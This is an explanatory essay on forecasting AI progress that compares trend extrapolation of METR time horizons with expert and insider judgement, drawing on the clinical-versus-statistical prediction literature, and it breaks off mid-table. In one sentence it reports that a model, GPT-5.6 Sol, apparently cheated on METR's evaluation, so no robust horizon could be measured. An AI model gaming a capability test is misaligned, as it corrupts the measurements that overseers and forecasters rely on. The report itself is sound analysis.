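# Expert judgement, insider knowledge and trend extrapolation in forecasting AI

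## What are the two ways of forecasting AI, and who counts as an insider?

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters can do this in two ways, either by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it, or by weighing everything they know and making an estimate.

A forecaster might ask, for example, how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% but sometimes 80%. At the end of 2025, the longest published 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5.

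Anyone with the data can forecast AI progress by extending a trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which revised earlier measurements, put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The future horizon is the present one × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time), so at that rate 320 minutes would grow to a little over 19 hours in a year. But the result depends on the starting year, which the forecaster has to choose. METR also gave doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which would bring the horizon to 37 and 92 hours respectively.

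The other way is to ask an expert. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI for years and now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 and revisited it in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median forecast to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a one-in-five chance to a result below about 15 hours and the same chance to one above about 40. Then Anthropic released Opus 4.6, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra replaced her forecast with a new guess of over 100 hours. Her reasons included that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 long tasks in METR's set at least some of the time, and the news that AI agents had written a C compiler and ported a large game.

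A *formal extrapolation* fits a stated curve to past measurements and extends it, so anyone who uses the same data and curve gets the same number. In a *judgemental forecast*, a person weighs the evidence without a fixed rule that others could apply to get the same answer. The figure of "over 100 hours" is judgemental because no formula derives it from a C compiler. Cotra's 24 hours is too, even though it starts from a trend line, because she moved from "under 20" to 24 using only her own sense of the evidence. People can also use judgement on questions for which nobody has a curve. In the same post, Cotra put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and said she no longer saw a solid trend that would rule out full automation soon.

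Small changes in the question change judgemental forecasts a lot. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, also gives a forecast for the end of 2026. It predicts a 50% horizon of years to decades, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the forecast horizon on the same tasks is hours or days.

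METR released a new set of tasks in November 2026, some of them far longer than the old ones. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which I take to be 40 hours. That is close to the curve that starts in 2023 and about double the long-run curve. It is also at the upper edge of Cotra's January range and far below her March guess, with a few weeks of the year left. I would not say that either method won, because the tasks changed between forecast and outcome, and this is only one question.

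### What the time horizon measures

Many arguments about AI forecasts rely on this measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and, for most tasks, uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to the results, with the chance of success falling as task length increases. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

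A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, who is slower than someone who knows the code. The tasks are tidy ones that a program can mark, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

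People disagree about how much the tidiness matters. METR's November update included work that calls for judgement, and the models did poorly on it. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further and compares the public trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released on AI use inside the companies. At 80% success, Naam's benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those horizons from a broader index of benchmark scores, so the conversion may explain some of the gap, though it would have to be very inaccurate to explain all of it.

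Measurement error is another problem, and it is worst for long tasks. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, and had estimated the times for the rest. It marked readings above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and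 validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of tasks for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How to score a forecast

Cotra's 80th percentile implies an 80% probability that the horizon at the end of 2026 would be no more than about 40 hours. The standard measure of such a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the horizon stays within 40 hours and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it goes over. Lower scores are better, and the scorer averages them over many questions.

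Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. A forecaster who says 80% and is right four times in five averages 0.16. This forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Rounding the 80% up to certainty would raise the average to 0.20, which is worse, because the one miss in five would then score 1. A score of 0.16 is hard to judge without knowing how a baseline, a simple mechanical forecast such as "the trend continues", would have scored on the same questions.

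To score a forecast, people also have to agree on what happened. The reported working week is almost exactly 40 hours, which is Cotra's threshold, so whether her forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64 could depend on measurement error.

### An early sorting of AI forecasts

Forecasts of more distant events could not yet be checked against outcomes, so people had to decide whom to trust by other means. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this openly in a 2023 literature review. It collected forecasts of transformative or general AI (roughly, AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or that matches people across most work) and sorted them into "model-based" and "judgment-based". Staff members then weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it.

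The model-based group contained five very different models. Cotra's "biological anchors" estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need, by comparison with brains and evolution, and extrapolated when someone could afford it. "Semi-informative priors", by Tom Davidson, treated past AI research as a run of failed trials and estimated how likely the next trial was to succeed. The other three extrapolated the rate of important discoveries, the technology for simulating a whole brain, and the historical spacing of great changes in the economy. The judgement-based forecasts came from a survey of 738 AI researchers by the project AI Impacts, the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of successful forecasters called Samotsvety, and two individuals, Cotra and the analyst Holden Karnofsky.

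| Forecast | Median date | Staff weight within its group |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | |
| Biological anchors | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Economic phase transitions | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Rate of insights | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Weighted aggregate* | *2089* | |
| **Judgement-based** | | |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 0.40 |
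| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, personal view | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Weighted aggregate* | *2045* | |

These dates are out of date. The Metaculus figure comes from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and by February 2026 the platform's median for general AI was 2033. The 44-year gap between the groups is still interesting, but it depends on how the forecasts were averaged and which models were included. Epoch AI averaged probabilities for the models but took a geometric average of odds for the judgements, and it cautioned that the choice of averaging method mattered even more than the weights. The models also disagreed widely, and with biological anchors alone the gap would have been seven years.

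The two categories also overlap. Cotra appears in both, because her model gave 2052 and her personal view two years later, which she reached by revising her inputs to the same model, was 2040. And "model-based" covers more than formal extrapolation, since Davidson's method counts failures and does not extend a curve of AI performance.

### Four kinds of expert

Staff at Epoch AI weighted ten forecasts, giving the survey of AI researchers one of the lowest weights and the Samotsvety forecasters one of the highest. Both groups could be called experts, a word that covers at least four kinds of people, who have seen different evidence and been tested in different ways.

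*Published AI researchers* know the technology at first hand, but usually only one part of it, and most don't know what the leading companies have yet to release. Surveys have asked them when AI will reach specific milestones, some of which have since been reached, generally earlier than they expected. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that these researchers have no track record on general AI, because nobody could have one yet. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adds that a specialist in one type of algorithm may never have had to think about trends across the field.

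*Superforecasters* are generalists with a proven record in past forecasting tournaments. Their forecasts have been tested far more rigorously than those of the other three groups, mostly on political and economic events a few months or years away. Many of them know little about AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of general AI by about 2048. Some of their other forecasts, about the growth of computing power, have already proved wrong.

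*Field trackers* follow AI closely using only public evidence. They read the technical reports and try the models on release, and many publish dated predictions. Their accuracy can be tested mostly on those predictions, and they usually chose the questions themselves. They also tend to be people who already thought AI was a big deal, a selection effect that 80,000 Hours sees in both Metaculus and Samotsvety. The groups can overlap, since Samotsvety's members are superforecasters who went on to study AI in depth.

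*Insiders* have access to unpublished facts about AI development. They are usually current or recent employees of an AI company, and they may have used a model months before the public hears about it. Few have a forecasting record outside their own company's announcements, and many have a financial interest in what they forecast.

Access makes someone an insider, and employment is only a rough guide to access. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The METR staff who saw that evidence are insiders on this subject, though Anthropic does not employ them, while an Anthropic employee who never saw it is closer to a field tracker. Former employees start out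 as insiders and move towards the public view as their knowledge becomes outdated. Cotra is a borderline case because METR sometimes tests models before release, but the reasons she gave for her March revision were all public.

Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even with similar training and the same data. An insider's forecast therefore combines private facts with a personal interpretation of them, and outsiders see only the forecast.

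Anthropic, for instance, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Unlike the outside analyst, Anthropic could see its own unreleased models. How much that access should have counted depends on how judgement relates to extrapolation, what makes judgement reliable when it departs from the trend, and how outsiders can tell whether an insider's forecasts carry information.

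## Is expert judgement anything more than a trend extended in the head?

Expert judgement is sometimes barely more than an extended trend. Cotra's January 2026 forecast started from METR's trend line and ended a few hours above it. But extending a trend also takes judgement, because someone has to decide which years to fit, what to measure, what level of ability counts as the milestone and what shape of curve to draw. Any one of these decisions can change a forecast by more than the few hours Cotra added.

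### The choices behind a trend line

At the end of 2025 the longest time horizon was about 5 hours. Twelve months later it would be about 16 hours if it doubled every 7 months, 35 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months, and 54 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months. All three doubling times come from METR's measurements, and they differ mainly in the years they cover.

The 7 months is METR's headline figure from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon and covered models from 2019 to 2025. The January 2026 revision left this long-run rate at 196 days, or about six and a half months, so rounding it to 7 lowers the year-end forecast by about two hours. The 4.3 months, or 131 days, is METR's revised estimate for models since 2023. The 3.5 months, which METR never published, comes from a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*. The post takes the midpoint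 between a 4-month doubling for models from 2024 and 2025 and a 3-month doubling for models from 2025 alone.

The revision also enlarged the set of tasks, and this changed the growth rate for recent years:

| Models fitted | Task set | Doubling time | 5 hours becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original and revised | 7 months | 16 hours |
| Since 2023 | Original | 5.4 months | 23 hours |
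| Since 2023 | Revised | 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | Original | 3.6 months | 50 hours |
| Midpoint in *METR Time Horizons* | Revised | 3.5 months | 54 hours |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 2.9 months | 88 hours |

The revised estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 24 to 53 hours after a year. That interval does not include uncertainty about which year to start from, and starting the trend line one year later raises the forecast to 88 hours. The choice of tasks also changes the slope, because it affects old and new models differently. On the revised set of tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

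Starting the trend line in a later year lets it reflect a real change sooner, but leaves fewer models to fit. *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's first hint that growth had sped up in 2024 rested on only six data points. The same post finds some support in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

The choice of measure can matter even more. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an AI has to operate a computer by sight than on METR's usual software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both horizons double every 7 months, the visual tasks lag by three to four years. If both double every 4.3 months, the lag is about two years. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about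 2 minutes.

Growth rates also vary between measures. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a doubling time of under 3 months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems, though the human completion times for it are estimates. By contrast, Naam reports that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

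A forecaster also has to choose a milestone. People usually want to know when AI could take over a job, but nobody has measured what time horizon that requires. METR's 2025 paper extended its trend to one month of work, or 167 hours, which AI would reach in 2030 at the long-run rate of one doubling every 7 months. Reaching a year of work would take another 3.6 doublings, or 25 months at that rate.

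The required reliability also matters. In METR's model, the horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, this gave 12 hours at 50% but about 70 minutes at 80%. That gap is more than three doublings, so even if horizons double every 4.3 months, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability should expect AI to reach a given task length over a year later than one who accepts 50%.

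METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. Its early part looks exponential, so small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. These are good reasons to describe the past with an exponential, but weaker reasons to expect it to last. METR accepts in its January note that general AI would arguably have an infinite time horizon, in which case growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

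### What Cotra's adjustment added

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR's revision. Opus 4.5's measured horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes. A year's growth would raise it to about 17.5 hours on the long-run trend, 22 hours on the trend since 2023 and 49 hours on the trend since 2024.

Cotra's median of 24 hours was therefore close to what she would have got by starting the line in 2023. Her adjustment was an informal choice of which years to use. It still had some value, because she spread her forecast over several possible trends, while a fitted line gives one number. Her range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, 15 to 40 hours, corresponds to doubling times from about seven and a half months down to four. She gave a one-in-five chance to anything faster, including the trend since 2024.

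A month later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the fastest trend in the table would have predicted about 9 hours and the slowest about 6.4. METR's confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes the predictions of all the trends. Although the 12-hour estimate seems to favour anyone who had adjusted upwards, it is too uncertain to show whether raising a year-end forecast from just under 20 hours to 24 was an improvement.

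The 12-hour estimate also depended on how METR analysed its data, as METR (2026) showed in a March review of its modelling assumptions. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fitted curve had to become flatter to allow for those failures, which raised the 50% horizon. When METR's analyst changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the model's record had only improved. Leaving out the publicly available tasks gave 7 hours 11 minutes, and a rough correction for errors in the human times gave about seven and a half hours. Other models' horizons moved much less without the public tasks, so on that analysis Opus 4.6 was close to the trend since 2023 instead of ahead of every trend. ErnestScribbler, however, found that taking account of people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

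Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours was also close to a trend extrapolation, though from a new and very uncertain starting point. Growing from 12 hours to 100 in ten months takes one doubling every 3.3 months, which is within the range of the published trends. METR's fastest trend, restarted from Opus 4.6, would give about 130 hours. The roughly 40 hours reported in November, though on different tasks, make her small adjustment look better than her large one.

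### Judgement inside a formal model

Larger forecasting models have more inputs that people have to choose. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, is an interactive model of when transformative AI will arrive. It uses scaling laws, the measured relation between an AI's performance and the computing power used to train it, to estimate how much computation such an AI would need. It then projects spending and technical progress forward to estimate when a developer could supply that much.

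Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, kept the model and replaced three of its inputs with forecasts from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some from fields other than AI.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
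| Yearly growth in that spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress (factors of ten per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| **Median arrival date** | **2036** | **2065** | **2052** |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The same equations give median dates 29 years apart. Growth in spending makes the largest difference because it compounds. At 60% a year, spending rises about 110-fold in ten years, compared with 2.6-fold at 10%. Epoch AI took its growth rates from historical trends, while the tournament's forecasters expected those trends to slow sharply. Some of them thought training costs had already levelled off, or that companies were about to run short of data or money. Their forecasts also closed in October 2022, before some of the research Epoch AI used.

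The superforecasters' inputs to the Direct Approach imply a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them for that probability, they gave 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters cannot have been doing anything like the model's calculation in their heads. They may have doubted that enough computing power would transform the economy, or they may never have worked out what their separate forecasts implied when combined. Their judgement involved more than extending a trend, but the disagreement does not show whether their answer or the model's was right.

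### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. The group also published a timeline model that extended METR's time horizons until AI could code better than the best human engineers. In some of the model's simulations, each doubling of the horizon took less time than the one before. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that the group had assumed this pattern rather than deriving it from the data, and that curves that later diverge widely fit the same few points.

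A simple case shows how much the shape matters. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times add up to 4.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 43 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months, whatever its starting level. After one year, a 5-hour horizon would have grown to 43 hours, compared with 35 at a constant doubling time. METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two. After three years, it would be about 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 years of full-time work, compared with about ten months of work if the doubling time stayed constant.

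Another critic reran the model's code and concluded that the result depended almost entirely on two assumptions, the shrinking doubling time and the amount by which AI would speed up AI research along the way. The group's later model is similarly sensitive. According to METR's January note, a single parameter, for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

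Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, replied that nobody can forecast general AI from data alone. He argued that any forecast that accounts for all the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing them in a model lets other people see and change them. He conceded that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the result, and that the write-up should perhaps have said more prominently how much the model relied on them. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo asked what the critics would use instead, since a plain exponential is also an assumption.

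Much of the disagreement is about what kind of evidence the model provides. If the modellers adjust the parameters until the answer feels right, the graph is no better evidence than their opinion. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably had to some extent. He added that working on the model had changed people's minds. Kokotajlo, for example, moved his expected date back to 2028 largely because of it. One critic thought that even honest intuitions did not justify single numbers, and that a forecaster with no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 should report the whole range.

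Titotal's objection seems right against anyone who read the model as an extrapolation of measured trends, but it does not show that a forecast relying less on judgement was available. The model is best read as a judgement-based forecast with its reasoning laid out, so its credibility depends heavily on how good the judgement behind it is.

The group's later revisions make its reasoning easy to follow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo had thought this would take an 80% time horizon of three years, but he cut the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of 4 months, if growth is exponential. In total,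 his median moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The other reasons included METR's new data and a shorter estimated doubling time. Lifland looked at the same data, chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and arrived at mid-2030.

### What judgement can do that a curve cannot

A fitted curve shows a change in a trend only after enough new measurements have come in, but someone who understands what is driving the trend may see the change coming. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth sped up in 2024 and 2025 because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could multiply this training cheaply while it was a small part of training costs, but not once it became a large part, so the post forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It also said that growth could instead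 speed up if AI became useful enough to accelerate research.

There is now some evidence for the second mechanism. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic, measured on an internal index of capabilities, was about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributed most of the current extra speed to AI doing research work. But the public time horizon has not clearly broken its trend since 2023 in either direction. The cases for a slowdown and a speed-up were both sensible and specific, so knowing the mechanisms was not enough to tell which would have the larger effect.

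Cotra's March post describes a different kind of break in the trend, which would come from the measure itself. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and its measured horizon would jump. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Data on short tasks could not have suggested this possibility, because it depends on how people organise work.

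People can also notice when a measure is becoming unreliable. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by early 2026 the best models were passing nearly everything. METR's David Rein called the Opus 4.6 estimate "extremely noisy", Understanding AI reported. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR then put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although only five of its 228 tasks were that long. METR could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in what Metavert describes as a case of a model cheating.

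Someone who kept fitting a line to those readings would eventually have seen progress appear to level off, because the test had run out of harder tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November, but the problem remains. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, who want monitoring systems that can detect sudden breaks in trends as well as extend them.

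Even a warning sign can take judgement to interpret. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 looked extraordinary at 50% success but lay on the existing trend line at 80%. One of them suspected measurement noise in the 50% figures. METR's March review makes that suspicion more plausible, because an overly flat curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. A forecaster who knew this would have changed their forecast less in response to the 12-hour figure than one who saw only the chart.

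Finally, experts can also judge questions for which there are no measurements. Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 depended on skills such as choosing what to investigate, for which there was no trend to extend. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply to choices such as a new research direction. A forecaster has to guess how far gains in the checkable tasks will carry over to those choices. Long projects with other people raise the same difficulty. METR's January note says the tasks cannot settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job unaided or would need a manager's usual feedback, because none of them involves repeated exchanges with a human.

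Judgement is most useful here, but also hardest to check. Within a year, we can measure how far off Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was, but a single outcome is little evidence of whether her 10% was a better estimate than 3% or 30%.

### Scenarios as statements of a shared view

People who follow AI closely tend to have a rough story in mind, in which coding is automated first, this speeds up AI research, and the resulting systems spread through the economy and into politics. But someone who says "general AI by 2030" has usually not said which abilities come first, how long each stage lasts, or what would show that the story was wrong.

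Writing a scenario forces forecasters to give those answers. *AI 2027* presents its writers' best guess, which drew on trends, war games and rounds of feedback. A participant in the dispute over its timeline model gave what is probably the most accurate account of how such work is done. By this account, forecasters start with general reasons for thinking that AI may soon matter enormously, write concrete stories that would follow from them, and then use models to check that the stories do not conflict with known trends. They are therefore using the model to test a view they already hold. Many other people tracking AI shared much of that view, so the scenario is a useful record of what they expected.

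The detail also makes the view testable, because a scenario with dates makes dozens of intermediate claims that its authors can grade long before the final event. In April 2026, they estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the story. Since the claims express a widely shared view, the grades are also some evidence about other trackers' judgement. Agreement between a scenario and its readers is much weaker evidence, because they mostly started from the same sources.

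A scenario's dates are a poor guide to how likely its authors think the events are. If each of ten successive steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening, but the detail can make it seem more likely than a bare forecast. A single scenario also doesn't cover the full range of expert opinion. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that some researchers at AI companies expect automated research even sooner than they do, while many others expect it later. Sarma and colleagues recommend using scenarios as defence planners do, to prepare for serious possibilities without first agreeing on how likely they are. Planners can then ask how the story would change if governments or companies acted differently, which they can't learn from a trend line fitted to past models.

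## When have experts beaten statistical models in other fields?

Researchers have compared tens of thousands of expert predictions in medicine, politics and business with simple statistical forecasts of the same events. The statistical forecasts were usually at least as accurate, and the exceptions help to explain when an expert's judgement is worth having.

### People and formulas with the same evidence

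The psychologist Paul Meehl started the modern debate with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. A psychologist can read the file and give an opinion, which Meehl called clinical prediction. Or a clerk can enter a few facts from the file into a formula derived from data on earlier prisoners, which is statistical prediction. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which both methods used the same information, and the clinicians did not do better in any of them.

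Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage is modest, but applying a formula takes much less time than getting a clinician's opinion, which is a reason to use the formula even when the two are equally accurate.

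Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules beat experts almost by definition when there are few possible outcomes, a computer can read the data, and people judge the predictions only on average. If 70% of patients with a certain set of test results relapse, a rule that predicts relapse for all of them is right 70% of the time. A doctor who knows only the test results, and who predicts relapse for 70% of these patients, is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because nothing in the results separates the patients who will relapse from those who won't. To beat 70%, the doctor has to know something about the patients that is not in the test results. The argument assumes that there have been enough similar patients to establish the 70%.

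*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that formulas giving every predictor equal weight do better than clinical intuition when both the predictors and the outcome are numbers. Such a formula puts the predictors on a common scale, makes sure that a higher number always points the same way, and adds them up. Nobody has fitted the weights to past outcomes, so statistical sophistication cannot explain the advantage. Consistency probably explains much of it, since the formula always gives the same answer for the same facts and people often don't. Choosing the predictors still takes expertise.

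Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the forecaster learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula does not include broken legs, which are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see the forecast has to change.

But people too often think they have found a broken leg. In 1966 another psychologist, Jack Sawyer, reviewed studies in which clinicians had extra information, such as an interview with the patient, and still found no evidence in their favour. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included interviews. People seem to be better at gathering new facts in interviews than at deciding how much weight to give them.

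Politics might seem to suit experts better, because there is no standard file of facts to put into a formula. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing political forecasts and published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's notes, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, participants answered each question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, based on how likely they thought each was. For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

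About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made roughly 28,000 of these predictions. According to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than the simple rule and every expert.

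Some experts forecast much better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. The worse forecasters, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", applied one big idea to many subjects, set aside whatever did not fit it, and often called an outcome certain or impossible. The better forecasters, whom he called "foxes", used several methods, looked for information in many places and were happy to say "maybe". They often raised objections to their own argument when they explained a forecast. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat guessing and sometimes beat the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much.

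The two groups did not differ in qualifications, political views or access to classified information. That should lower expectations of AI insiders, but it is not decisive, because Tetlock's questions covered a wide range of subjects and few intelligence analysts can have known secrets relevant to more than a handful of them. But someone at an AI company who has used an unreleased model knows something directly relevant to next month's test scores.

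Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine. The Iraq War may be an exception. When an interviewer asked which experts had been most accurate about it, Tetlock named the regional specialists (Long Now, 2007). But this is only one case, and he was judging the forecasts in hindsight.

### How long an analyst's advantage lasts

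Experts have a better record in forecasting company earnings. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share, which is its profit divided by the number of shares. Time-series models forecast the same figure using only the company's past earnings. *The Superiority of Analyst Forecasts as Measures of Expectations* (Brown and Rozeff, 1978) compared analysts' forecasts for 50 companies between 1972 and 1975 with those of three time-series models, each of which needed 20 years of quarterly data. The analysts' errors were typically smaller for forecasts one to five quarters ahead.

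Brown, Hagerman and colleagues traced analysts' lead over time-series models to two advantages in *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings* (1987). Analysts made better use of the information available on the first day the model could produce a forecast, including far more than past earnings. They also published their forecasts after that day and could use newer information, an advantage that, unlike the first, requires no skill at interpreting evidence.

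Accounting researchers came to regard analysts' superiority over time-series models as settled, and many stopped working on the models. But the early studies covered mostly large, stable companies and rarely looked more than a year ahead. *A Re-Examination of Analysts' Superiority Over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings* (Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues, 2012) compared analysts with about the simplest baseline possible, a forecast that earnings will not change. The baseline was more accurate at longer ranges, for smaller or younger companies, and when analysts predicted a fall or a large change in earnings.

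Their 2010 draft gives detailed figures, based on forecasts for about 10,900 companies between 1983 and 2008. The analysts' lead is the average error of the "no change" forecast minus the average error of the analysts' forecast, as a percentage of the share price:

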